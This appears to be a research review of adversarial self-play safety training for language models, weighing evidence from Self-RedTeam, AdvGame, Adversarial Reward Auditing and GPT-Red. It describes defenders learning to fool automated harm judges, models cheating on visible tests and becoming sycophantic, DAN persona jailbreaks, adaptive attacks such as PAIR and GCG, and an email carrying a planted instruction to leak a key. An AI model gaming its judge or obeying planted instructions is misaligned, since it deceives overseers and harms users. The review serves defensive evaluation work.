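When a defender's attack success rate falls after training, it may be giving fewer harmful replies, or more of its harmful replies may be passing the judge. The judge used in training can't tell these apart, because it scores both as an improvement. Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think that Self-RedTeam's gains don't depend on the judge that set the rewards:

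- They trained a defender with Qwen3Guard as the judge and scored it with WildGuard.
- They ran attacks that write new prompts for each target, and scored the results with separate judges.
- Some of their benchmarks have predefined labels.

### Changing the judge

If the defender had learned a trick that works only on Qwen3Guard, WildGuard would have flagged the replies and the attack success rate would have stayed high. Swapping judges can't detect a trick that works on both. Suppose 5% of the defender's replies are harmful and the training judge passes all of them. A second judge that catches 90% of harmful text in general, but only 20% of this kind, would flag 1% of all the defender's replies as harmful.

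Judges share some weaknesses, such as missing harm in replies written as stories, and WildGuard and Qwen3Guard may share others. That could explain why, in Lee and colleagues' runs against WildGuard, missed harm rose when measured with gpt-oss but not with Qwen3Guard, though gpt-oss may simply have raised more false alarms.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the main defenders, which were trained against WildGuard. A defender trained against Qwen3Guard had no chance to learn WildGuard's particular weaknesses. The direct test is to score a defender trained against WildGuard with something other than WildGuard.

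The attacks that write new prompts come closer to this. GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, judged the X-Teaming conversations, and the attacker could adapt to the trained defender. But Liu and colleagues tested only 50 harmful behaviours sampled from HarmBench, with ten attack plans per behaviour and three turns per plan. X-Teaming's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 88% to 80%, a difference of about four behaviours, which could easily be chance.

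### Predefined labels and shortened answers

A predefined label describes the prompt and is set before any model answers it. XSTest, for example, labels a question about killing a process as harmless. This prevents the judge from misclassifying the prompt, but something still has to classify the reply. Ai2, the research institute that released WildGuard, notes that benchmarks such as HarmBench and XSTest require a judgement on whether the response is harmful or a refusal.

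WildGuard probably made that judgement. Liu and colleagues state that it scored the defender trained with Qwen3Guard on 11 measures, including the four benchmarks they describe as relying on predefined labels. If WildGuard also classified the main defenders' replies, the same judge determined both the training rewards and the test scores. A phishing email that WildGuard misclassified as a refusal in training would then count as a refusal in the test too, even though the benchmark correctly labels the prompt as harmful.

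Liu and colleagues also gave the classifier only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer, roughly 380 words of English. A defender that began with a long preamble and gave the dangerous instructions after that point would have passed, however good the classifier was.

Reply lengths suggest that the cut at 512 tokens affects some defenders more than others. On AlpacaEval-2, a set of ordinary requests, a Llama model without safety training averaged 2,333 characters per answer, which is nearly 600 tokens at four characters per token. After self-play alone, the average was 582 characters, so few answers would reach the limit. The main version of the method, which also trains on ordinary conversations, averaged 1,926 characters, and many of its answers would exceed the limit. The cut may have hidden harm in both the original model and the trained one, so it could have made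 the improvement look larger or smaller. Scoring the full answers would show how much the cut changed the measured improvement.

### Rescoring by another team

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* provides a better check. It tested the Qwen2.5-7B defender that Liu and colleagues released, using Ai2's evaluation suite with two changes. GPT-4o was the judge, and it was asked whether each reply was harmful instead of whether the reply was a refusal. The table gives attack success rates before and after Self-RedTeam training.

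| Benchmark | Self-RedTeam's own tests | Rescoring with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, adversarial | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 41.1% |
| HarmBench, adversarial | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 16.8% |
| HarmBench, plain | 16.3% → 4.4% | 11.9% → 3.8% |
| WildGuard test set, adversarial | 30.3% → 17.9% | 38.6% → 22.0% |
| WildGuard test set, plain | 2.7% → 0.2% | 3.9% → 0.5% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 36.3% |

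On five of the six benchmarks, the improvement was similar in both sets of tests. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell by 43% in the original tests and 41% in the rescoring, and the rate on adversarial HarmBench fell by 42% and 47% respectively. Because the rescoring involved a different team, judge and question, the similar results are good evidence that most of the gain on these prompts is real. GPT-4o could still miss some of the same harmful responses as WildGuard, but a defender that had mainly learned to fool WildGuard would be unlikely to do this well in the rescoring.

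The exception is DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona that can "do anything now" and has no restrictions. Liu and colleagues measured a fall of 43%, but the rescoring showed no fall. This may be because WildGuard misses harmful replies written in a persona's voice, or because GPT-4o flags harmless ones. The AdvGame researchers also trained a Llama defender with Self-RedTeam's public code, and its DAN rate fell by 34%, compared with 56% in the original paper's tests of Llama. This result also suggests that the gain on DAN is smaller than first reported, although it comes from a separate training run.

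Differences between the two protocols could also explain the DAN result. The released model may not be the version that produced the figures in the middle column, and the teams may have used different prompts or generation settings. The unchanged rate of 36.3% could also be a coincidence or a copying error. People could determine which judge was right by labeling the DAN replies that both judges scored.

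The benchmarks in this table use fixed prompts. HarmBench's adversarial set, for instance, contains attacks that other researchers generated against 22 older models. The AdvGame researchers also used HarmBench's requests to run attacks that adapt to the model under test, and the gains depended heavily on the attack.

| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Original model | After Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% |
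| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame's trained attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% |

The success rates of PAIR and TAP, which keep rewriting a request in ordinary language, fell by only about a sixth. The defender is therefore less robust against an attacker who can keep trying than the fixed prompts suggest. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to count a harmless response as a success, so the true success rates may be lower.

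### A human audit of the replies that pass

All of these checks replace one automated judge with another. To measure the training judge's misses directly, people have to read replies that it passed. Schwinn and colleagues did not label that half of the data.

Let *m* be the share of passed replies that are harmful. If auditors draw *n* passed replies at random, the chance that none of them is harmful is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving gives the largest *m* that a clean audit leaves plausible:

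$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

**If auditors find no harm in 3,000 passed replies, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of all passed replies are harmful.** If the true share were higher, an audit of this size would find at least one harmful reply more than 95% of the time.

The limit rises if the auditors do find some:

| Harmful replies found in 3,000 | Upper limit on *m*, at 95% confidence |
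|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.57% |

The miss rate *M* in the earlier formulas is a share of all replies, including flagged ones, so it equals *m*(1 − *J*) and can't exceed *m*. After a clean audit, the average true harm rate on these prompts is therefore at most

$$H \le J + \frac{3}{n}.$$

For a defender at an exact equilibrium with fixed replies, *J* is zero, so the bound on harm comes from the audit alone. Today's defenders are not at that point. If a judge flags 21.4% of the replies, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B on WildJailbreak, 3,000 clean samples bound true harm at about 21.5%. Lowering that bound requires checking the flagged replies for false alarms.

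A second judge can help auditors find harmful replies that the training judge missed. Suppose the training judge passes 100,000 replies and another judge flags 2,000 of these. The auditors read 500 of the 2,000 and find 60 harmful, then read 2,500 of the other 98,000 and find none. The flagged group contains about 240 harmful replies, or 0.24% of the total, and at most about 0.12% of the other 98,000 are harmful. A random sample of 3,000 from all 100,000 would probably have included only about seven harmful replies, too few to show what kinds the training judge misses. The auditors still need the sample from the other 98,000, because both judges may pass the same harmful text.

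### The worst prompt can escape

An audit measures an average over the sampled prompts, while the equilibrium theorem covers every prompt. Suppose the defender always answers one prompt in a collection of 10,000 with working malware, and the judge always passes it. An audit of 3,000 replies to randomly chosen prompts has a 74% chance of missing it. Even correctly assessing the replies to all 10,000 prompts would give an average harm rate of only 0.01%, but someone who knew that prompt would get malware every time.

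Auditors would need 3,000 clean replies to a single prompt to bound its harm rate at 0.1%. Doing this for 1,000 prompts would take three million labels, and prompts that nobody thought to include would remain untested.

The trained attacker is a convenient source of audit prompts but a poor one, because it learns to avoid prompts that expose the judge's misses. An audit of its prompts could therefore find no misses even if the judge makes them. Prompts from human testers don't have this bias.

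Repeated replies to the same prompt also give less information than the same number of replies to different prompts. If auditors read 30 replies to each of 100 prompts, and the defender nearly always treats a given prompt the same way, they have effectively tested about 100 cases instead of 3,000. The limit is then closer to 3% than to 0.1%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares automated and human reviews of scientific papers, resamples whole papers when it calculates uncertainty because comments on one paper are not independent. An audit could resample whole prompts in the same way, or use a new prompt for each reply.

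The defender should also be tested with the same settings people will use. Liu and colleagues tested their defenders at a temperature of zero, which makes the model give its most probable reply. Chat services usually sample from the model's possible replies, so users may see harmful replies that never appear at temperature zero.

### How rater error affects the limit

The 3/*n* rule assumes that auditors recognise every harmful reply. If they recognise only a share *s* of them, a clean audit gives

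$$m \lesssim \frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

With *s* at 50%, the limit from 3,000 replies doubles to 0.2%. On specialist subjects, which most raters can't check, *s* could be far lower. If *s* is close to zero for some kind of text, a clean audit provides almost no evidence about that kind of text.

Raters also label some harmless replies as harmful. If they do so 1% of the time and 0.1% of replies are truly harmful, a sample of 3,000 replies will yield about 30 false labels of harm and only three correct ones. Experts could correct most of these mistakes by rereading the 33 flagged replies, but they would not find any harmful reply that the first raters had passed.

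Auditors can estimate *s* by planting replies that experts know to be harmful. If the raters catch 80 of 100, *s* is about 80%, provided the planted replies are as hard to recognise as the real misses. That condition is hard to meet because the most worrying misses are of kinds nobody has noticed yet.

The raters should not know what the judge decided. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls raters towards agreeing with it. If an audit contains only replies that the judge passed, the raters could guess the verdict without seeing it. Mixing in flagged and planted replies prevents this.

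### Retraining voids the audit

Once developers train the defender further, its replies come from a different policy and the old sample no longer describes them. The KL divergence limits how far the miss rate can move. Suppose the audited defender's share of harmful replies that pass is *m*, the retrained one's is *m′*, and the retrained policy has an average KL divergence *K* from the audited one on the same prompts. Then

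$$m'\ln\frac{m'}{m} + (1-m')\ln\frac{1-m'}{1-m} \le K.$$

Here both shares are of all replies, and the judge stays the same. In the worst case, the miss rate can rise from 0.1% to about 0.8% with a divergence of 0.01, and to about 3.7% with a divergence of 0.1. Most updates would do much less damage, but the developers can't tell from the old audit which kind they have made, so they would need a new audit before repeating the 0.1% claim.

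The same applies when developers use the audit's findings to fix the defender. If they train it on the misses the auditors found and then test it on the same prompts, a clean result mostly shows that it learned those prompts.

### Correcting the judge's count

Audits are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to combine a small number of human labels with a large number of automated verdicts. The oldest method is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The earlier formula for random error, averaged over all replies, gives *J* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*H*, where *a* and *b* are again the judge's error rates on harmless and harmful replies. Solving for the true harm rate gives the correction:

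$$\hat H = \frac{J - a}{1 - a - b}.$$

If a judge with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2 flags 17% of replies, the estimate is (0.17 − 0.1)/0.7 = 10%. The corrected verdicts that Cai and colleagues use in training would average to the same value. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval, as well as a way to divide up the human labelling that shortens the interval.

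The correction can give impossible results when it rests on few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, only three labelled items from one film catalogue could be used to estimate one of the error rates, and three of the four corrected figures for that catalogue were negative. Negative estimates are more likely when the defender is safe. If developers take *a* to be 2% and the judge flags only 1% of the defender's replies, the estimated harm rate is negative.

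A more serious difficulty is that *a* and *b* have to be right for the model being tested. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* estimated a judge's error rates from 164 labelled pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. In none of the labelled pairs were both comments written by human reviewers, although the full set included such pairs. The paper assumes that the error rates carry over to the full set, and calls this assumption plausible but untested.

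*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption across models. Two language models answered exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, two others judged the answers, and the answer key showed which verdicts were right. The table gives 1 − *a* − *b*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

| Subject and judge | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
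|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much better at telling right from wrong in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's. To see what this does to the correction, write κ for 1 − *a* − *b*. If developers measure κ on one model and use it for another whose false alarm rate is the same, the estimate becomes

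$$\hat H_{\text{new}} = \frac{\kappa_{\text{new}}}{\kappa_{\text{old}}} \times H_{\text{new}}.$$

With Mistral Large's biology figures, an estimate could be about four times too high or too low, depending on which model supplied the error rates. Fiedler found a case in which sharing error rates between models led to a confident but reversed ranking of the better and worse models. In simulations, a large enough difference in κ made the corrected comparison less accurate than one based on the raw verdicts.

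### Why the labels must come from the trained defender

Training a defender changes the judge's error rates, which can matter a lot when comparing the defender before and after training. In the earlier example of a judge with 97.4% recall, the judge flagged only 10 of the defender's 36 harmful replies after training. Suppose that these 36 replies came from 1,000 prompts and that the judge raised no false alarms.

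| Source of the judge's error rates | *b* | Corrected harm rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from before training | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Replies from the trained defender | 72.2% | 3.6% |

The true harm rate is 3.6%, but correcting the judge's figure of 1.0% with error rates from the starting model barely changes it. The corrected figure looks more rigorous, and it could even make a failure look like a success. In the example of a defender trained with a penalty weight of 0.1, true harm rose from 10.1% to 14.2% while judged harm fell almost to zero. Correcting with the starting model's error rates would still give a harm rate of almost zero.

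Measuring *b* on the trained defender requires finding enough of its harmful replies, including those the judge passed. If 0.1% of replies are harmful, auditors would have to read about 30,000 replies to find 30 harmful ones. Reading that many would also give them a good direct estimate of the harm rate, so they would have little need for the correction.

At an exact equilibrium, the formula stops working. The judge flags nothing, so *J* is zero. If the defender still gives some harmful replies, the judge passes all of them, so *b* is 1 and *a* is 0. The correction is then zero divided by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case by assuming that 1 − *a* − *b* is not zero when it derives the estimate's large-sample behaviour. Error rates taken from another model would give a number, but it could never be above zero, however much harm the judge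 missed.

A newer method called PPI++ avoids the division. Developers have people label a random sample of the defender's replies and run the judge on both that sample and a much larger unlabelled set. The estimate is

$$\hat H = \bar h_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\big(J_{\text{unlabelled}} - J_{\text{labelled}}\big),$$

where the first term is the harm rate that people found and λ is a weight chosen to reduce the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose people find harm in 4% of 500 replies, the judge flags 1.5% of those and 1.2% of 20,000 others, and λ is 0.5. The estimate is 4 + 0.5 × (1.2 − 1.5) = 3.85%. The judge only adjusts for whether the labelled sample happened to contain more flagged replies than usual, so its misses don't bias the result.

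PPI++ stayed more accurate than the Rogan-Gladen correction in Fiedler's simulations, but it generally needs human labels for each model it evaluates. It also saves less labelling as the defender approaches equilibrium. When the judge flags nothing in either set, the adjustment is zero and the estimate is the harm rate in the human-labelled sample. If that rate is also zero, resampling the labels, the usual way to calculate uncertainty, would give an interval from zero to zero, and developers would have to use the 3/*n* limit instead.

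## Which changes to the game or the judge narrow the gap?

An audit only measures the harm that a judge misses. Developers can reduce that harm by changing how the judge compares replies, what it reads, what reward each player gets, or who judges. AdvGame changes the first three at once.

### Comparing replies side by side

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the attacker and the defender are separate models. The attacker writes two versions of each seed prompt, and the defender writes two replies to each version. A general language model judges which reply to each version is better, and training makes the defender more likely to write that reply and less likely to write the other. The judge also compares the two winning replies, one from each version, and this comparison is used to train the attacker.

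The paper's argument for comparisons is that language models give unreliable scores but are better at choosing between two texts. Some errors do cancel in a comparison. Let *g*(*y*) be the score that a judge without errors would give reply *y*. Suppose the real judge adds an error *b* to every reply to the same request, and a further error *e*(*y*) that depends on the reply. Then

$$\hat g(y) - \hat g(y') = g(y) - g(y') + e(y) - e(y').$$

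The shared error *b* drops out, so a judge that marks every reply about chemistry three points too low still ranks those replies correctly. The attacker also gains nothing from such an error, because both of its versions come from the same seed and the judge sees only the seed and the replies.

Comparing replies does not remove errors that depend on the reply. Suppose a judge without errors would give a phishing email 1 out of 10 and a refusal 4. If the real judge adds four points to any reply that contains warnings, an email with warnings gets 5 and beats the refusal. Comparisons therefore do little to prevent misses that depend on style, which are the kind a defender can learn to produce.

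Training can also magnify a slight preference. If the judge prefers one reply to another in a share *P* of comparisons, the defender's best policy multiplies the starting odds between them by

$$\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where β is again the weight on staying close to the starting model. AdvGame sets β to 0.1. If the judge prefers the email to the refusal 60% of the time, its odds rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A defender that began with one such email for every 1,000 refusals would end with about 58. The same formula helps when the judge is right more often than not, since random mistakes then only slow the defender's progress towards the better reply.

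Comparisons also remove the zero threshold that the equilibrium theorem uses to separate safe replies from unsafe ones. AdvGame's preferences depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every reply's score wouldn't change them. If both replies are harmful, one of them still wins. AdvGame has an equilibrium, but that equilibrium doesn't guarantee that every reply is safe, even by the judge's own standard.

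### What AdvGame's judge reads and rewards

The judge doesn't receive the attacker's rewritten prompt, so alarming wording in that prompt can't directly influence the verdict on a reply. But the same language model, given different instructions, also runs a separate faithfulness check, which has to read the rewritten prompt to decide whether it keeps the seed's meaning. An attacker can still try to mislead that check.

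If the faithfulness check wrongly rejects a rewrite that would have broken the defender, the defender never replies to that rewrite, so it learns nothing from it. A rejected rewrite also loses automatically to an accepted one, so the attacker learns to avoid that kind of attack.

For harmful seeds, the judge's published instructions reward *deflection*, which means engaging with the request while steering away from what it asks for. A plain refusal gets 3 to 5 points out of 10, while a reply that deflects decently gets 6 or 7, with "leaking minor operational details while staying informative" as the example. So a reply that leaks a little scores higher than a refusal even when the judge applies its instructions correctly. The defender can score higher than both by giving safe information and leaking nothing, so its best reply is harmless. But a person who collects small details from several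 replies could benefit from the replies that leak.

AdvGame also changes what the attacker earns. Simply negating the defender's reward would pay the attacker for causing gibberish, so AdvGame swaps the two goals instead:

| Seed | Defender's reply should | Attacker wants the reply to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect | Comply |
| Benign | Comply | Deflect |

The swap could also make the attacker more willing to expose misses. In Self-RedTeam, an attacker that draws out a phishing email loses the round if the judge passes the email. In AdvGame, the judge scores the defender by comparing how well replies deflect, and scores the attacker by comparing how well they comply. It might prefer a phishing email with warnings to a refusal when scoring the defender, but still recognise the email as compliance when scoring the attacker. The attacker would then have a reason to keep sending the prompt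 that produced the email.

Unfortunately, the defender would also have a reason to keep writing the email, because it wins its own comparison by doing so. Both players can gain from the same mistake by the judge, which can't happen in a zero-sum game. Developers could at least look for replies that win both as a deflection and as compliance, since the judge probably got one of the two comparisons wrong. This check would miss replies that the judge got wrong in both comparisons.

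### How well does AdvGame work?

AdvGame has one version trained on preferences and another trained on numerical scores. The table gives their results as percentages. GPT-4o, which was not used to compute the rewards, judged the replies to the WildJailbreak and DAN prompts.

| Model and test | Original | Trained on preferences | Trained on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, attack success on WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 8.5 | 22.3 |
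| Qwen2.5-7B, attack success on DAN | 36.3 | 10.3 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, attack success with PAIR | 45.0 | 7.2 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attack success on WildJailbreak | 58.6 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attack success on DAN | 49.3 | 42.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attack success with PAIR | 42.5 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 98.8 | 69.9 | 45.6 |

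For Qwen, training on preferences rather than scores gave a much safer defender that answered about as many harmless prompts. For Llama, training on scores gave lower attack success rates, but that defender refused more than half of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. It also scored only 20.7 on ArenaHard, a test of general usefulness, compared with 41.0 for the defender trained on preferences. Much of the score-trained defender's apparent safety may come from refusing too readily.

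The preference version's Llama defender still gave harmful replies to 42.0% of the DAN prompts, slightly fewer than the original model but more than the 32.3% that the same researchers measured for Self-RedTeam.

It would be easy to credit the pairwise judge with the fall from 22.3% to 8.5% on Qwen, but the two versions also use different learning algorithms. The researchers therefore changed the judge while keeping the algorithm fixed, using Qwen2.5-7B:

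- With the preference algorithm, a judge that scored each reply alone produced higher training rewards but a less safe and less useful defender than the pairwise judge did.
- With the scoring algorithm, the pairwise judge made the defender safer but noticeably less useful. The researchers therefore used the judge that scores replies alone for their main results.

Safety improved with the pairwise judge under both algorithms, so the judge probably accounts for some of the improvement. Its effect on usefulness depended on the algorithm. The higher rewards under the first algorithm don't prove that the defender exploited the judge, because the two reward curves came from different judges. The fall in safety and usefulness is better evidence of exploitation, though the paper doesn't claim that the result will hold everywhere.

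The published instructions for the pairwise judge ask it to score both replies from 0 to 10, so the benefit may come from reading the replies together instead of from avoiding scores.

The preference version also generates its training text with a running average of the model's recent weights, and the defender was less safe without this averaging. In the December 2025 preprint, the researchers don't test the hidden prompt, the faithfulness check or the swapped rewards separately, so their individual contributions are unknown.

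The comparison with Self-RedTeam is even less controlled. AdvGame reduced Qwen's WildJailbreak rate to 8.5%, while the same researchers measured 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. But AdvGame used a 32-billion-parameter judge for Qwen instead of a 7-billion-parameter one, trained two models, and allowed each run up to 768 GPU-hours (48 hours on 16 GPUs), compared with roughly 8 to 16 GPU-hours for Self-RedTeam.

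### A stronger judge

A simpler remedy is to keep the game and replace the judge. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B against Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, eight of 11 safety measures improved, with an average relative gain of 4.0%. The gains were larger on the adversarial benchmarks:

| Measure | WildGuard as judge | Qwen3Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 48.9% | 44.1% |
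| Attack success, WildGuard test set | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 16.1% | 14.2% |
| Attack success, DAN | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 96.0% | 94.9% |

WildGuard scored at least the first three measures, which should have favoured the defender trained with WildGuard as its judge. The defender trained with Qwen3Guard still did better on all three. This suggests that training with Qwen3Guard helped, although WildGuard's scores can't reveal failures that both judges miss.

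A stronger judge can reduce both misses and false alarms on average. But the equilibrium guarantee depends on the worst text, and a judge can improve on average without improving there. Even the strongest judge in Wang's maths experiments ended up accepting more than half of the wrong answers.

AdvGame also compares a 7-billion-parameter judge with its usual 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge gave higher rewards, which the paper interprets as a possible sign that the players were exploiting it. Developers who choose a judge by how quickly rewards rise could therefore choose the one easiest to fool.

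### Training an auditor to catch exploits

A fixed judge has the same weaknesses throughout training. Beigi and colleagues try to find and block them with Adversarial Reward Auditing. In the first stage, a model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A small classifier called the Auditor learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker also gets more reward when it escapes detection, so the two improve together.

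In the second stage, the Auditor stops learning and helps to train a new model. If the reward model gives a reply the score *R*, and the Auditor estimates a probability *A* that the reply is genuinely good, the new model receives

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma},$$

where γ sets how strongly the Auditor's doubts reduce the reward.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the Auditor kept sycophancy at 36.4%, close to its starting level, compared with 67.6% under ordinary training. Helpfulness barely changed (78.6 compared with 79.2). On programming tasks, cheating on visible tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, and the model solved slightly more problems on hidden tests.

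Part of the benefit came from the Hacker's examples themselves. When Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on those examples instead of using an Auditor, sycophancy was 43.1% and cheating was 32.3%. Both rates were lower than with ordinary training but higher than with Auditor training.

The Auditor still needs labels, and these come from two places. Its examples of good answers are replies that people preferred, which the researchers also check against a known standard for the task. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring replies may be good. The researchers therefore select suspicious ones with

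$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

*G* is the Hacker's reply's score minus the preferred reply's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected replies' scores. If the preferred reply scores 2, the rejected reply scores 1 and the Hacker's reply scores 4, *G* is 2. *C* measures how closely two directions in the reward model's activations match: the direction from the rejected reply to the Hacker's reply, and the direction from the rejected reply to the preferred reply. It is 1 when they match exactly.

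The example's suspicion score is 1.6 when *C* is 0.2, but only 0.2 when *C* is 0.9. This rule can therefore miss an exploit whose activations in the reward model resemble those of a very good answer. The Auditor reads the same activations, so it may be unable to detect a kind of harm that the reward model doesn't represent.

This method suits tests of sycophancy and programming because there is often a known answer or a hidden test to check against. No such check exists for whether a paragraph gives dangerous help. An Auditor for jailbreaks would have to rely on human labels, so it would miss any harm that the raters overlook.

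The reward formula would also need changing. In the earlier example with a penalty weight of 0.1, a missed harmful answer scored 0.5, a refusal scored 0, and the missed answer's share rose from 0.1% to 14.2%. If the Auditor gave that answer a probability of 0.1 and γ were 1, the answer's reward would fall to 0.05 and its share would reach only about 0.2%, but it would still score higher than a refusal.

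Harmful answers that the judge already detects could become more common. They score −1 in the example. If the Auditor also gave them a probability of 0.1, the formula would raise their score to −0.1, and their share would rise from under 0.001% to about 4%. A safety game would need a rule that lowers the reward for suspected exploits whether that reward is positive or negative.

Developers could instead let the judge learn throughout the game, but it would then need its own reward. If it earned more for agreeing with its past verdicts, a miss could persist indefinitely, since neither the judge nor the defender would gain by changing its response. Training the agents to cooperate doesn't solve this either. Liu and colleagues mention WaltzRL, a system that trains agents together for safety, as concurrent work. In any such system, if a single judge's verdict rewards all the agents, they can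 all gain from its misses. New human labels on the defender's latest replies would give the judge outside information, but the audits would have to be repeated.

### Payoffs that a program can check

Some games hardly need a judge of harm. Suppose an AI agent is sorting someone's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to send a secret key to an outside address. A program can check whether the key was sent without deciding whether a paragraph sounds dangerous or what the reader might do with it.

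*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's system uses such checks. The attacker can change only a specified part of what the defender reads, such as an email, a web page or a file. It tries out attacks on the defender before submitting a final one. The defender then has to ignore the planted instruction and finish its original task.

The scoring depends on the type of attack:

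| Type of attack | What determines the reward |
|---|---|
| The user tries to override the developer's instructions | A program checks a rule, such as never revealing a PIN |
| Someone plants an instruction in material the agent reads | Whether the attack achieved its assigned goal within the rules, and whether the defender finished its task |
| The user seeks harmful help in a conversation | A rubric measures how close the reply is to a maximally harmful answer |

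When the checks are exact, the two-step argument behind the equilibrium theorem can give a guarantee about real events. Suppose the attacker earns a point whenever the defender carries out a planted instruction, and the defender always earns more by ignoring the instruction. If some permitted attack works with probability *p*, the attacker could send it every time, so at equilibrium the attacks it already sends must succeed at least that often. But if those attacks ever succeeded, the defender could earn more by ignoring the planted instructions. So *p* must be zero for every permitted attack.

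This argument works even if the two players' rewards are not exact opposites, and the check has no misses to account for. The argument still requires an equilibrium, and it covers only the event that the program checks. For example, a program that searches for a PIN may overlook a reply that spells it out in words. An agent that never sends the key might still delete a file if the rule doesn't mention deletion.

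Requiring the defender to finish its task also makes constant refusal a losing strategy. But if attackers earned points for every unfinished task, they could win by destroying the information that the defender needs. Like the prompt that a judge always flags, such an attack would make the defender lose whatever it did. Wallace and colleagues usually check the attacker's success and the defender's task separately, so sabotage alone needn't earn the attacker anything. When an attacker replaces an image in the defender's search results, the rules also require the original task to remain solvable.

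Programs and language models still judge together whether each attack stayed within the rules, and an invalid attack gets no reward. If these checks wrongly reject a realistic attack, the attacker learns to avoid it. If they accept an impossible one, the defender trains against a threat it won't meet.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the type in the table's first row. Wallace and colleagues report that the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in harder tests, which used strong attacks and types of task that GPT-5.6 had not seen in training. Exact scoring therefore doesn't make a model robust to every attack.

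These results also do not test an equilibrium, because the production model, GPT-5.6, was not one of the players that had adapted together. GPT-Red trained against a group of other defenders, and OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

Even this kind of scoring can go wrong. When Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on attacks that people had written, the grader recorded one success, but a person who inspected the case found that the attack had failed. The mistake was easy to confirm because the attack had a definite goal. By contrast, two experts might disagree about whether a vague answer to a chemistry question would help someone make a weapon.

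For ordinary jailbreaks, OpenAI still has to score harm with a rubric. Wallace and colleagues add two filters to stop the attacker from winning with pointless or unrealistic prompts. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and request only a superficial change, such as a translation, since the reply would give the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't look like plausible conversations. Neither filter catches harmful replies that the rubric scores as safe.

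### Which errors does each remedy reduce?

| Change | Misses | False alarms | Where errors can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies side by side | Removes errors common to all replies to a request | Removes errors common to all replies to a request | Harmful replies in a style that the judge favours |
| Hiding the attack prompt and checking faithfulness | Little direct effect | Should reduce those caused by alarming prompts | The faithfulness check |
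| Swapping the attacker's goals | May encourage the attacker to expose some | Stops gibberish from winning automatically | Replies that benefit both players |
| Using a stronger judge | Should reduce them on average | Should reduce them on average | Rare texts that the new judge misses |
| Training an auditor | Could reduce kinds that its labels cover | Little direct effect | Harm that the labels or activations don't reveal |
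| Checking a defined event with a program | Removes them if the check is exact | Removes them if the check is exact | Events outside the rule |

Only exact checks turn the theorem into a guarantee about the defender's behavior, so developers should use them wherever they can define the unwanted event in advance. For open-ended harm, AdvGame has the largest measured improvement, but its figures depend on automated judges. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor targets exploits most directly but has not yet been tested on jailbreaks.

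Developers can use exact checks and a harm rubric in the same training run, as OpenAI did for GPT-Red, but they should report the failure rate for each separately. If a defender faces 9,000 prompt injections and 1,000 jailbreaks, and fails on none of the injections and 5% of the jailbreaks, its combined failure rate is 0.5%. That is a tenth of its failure rate on the jailbreaks, where the judge may also have missed some harm.
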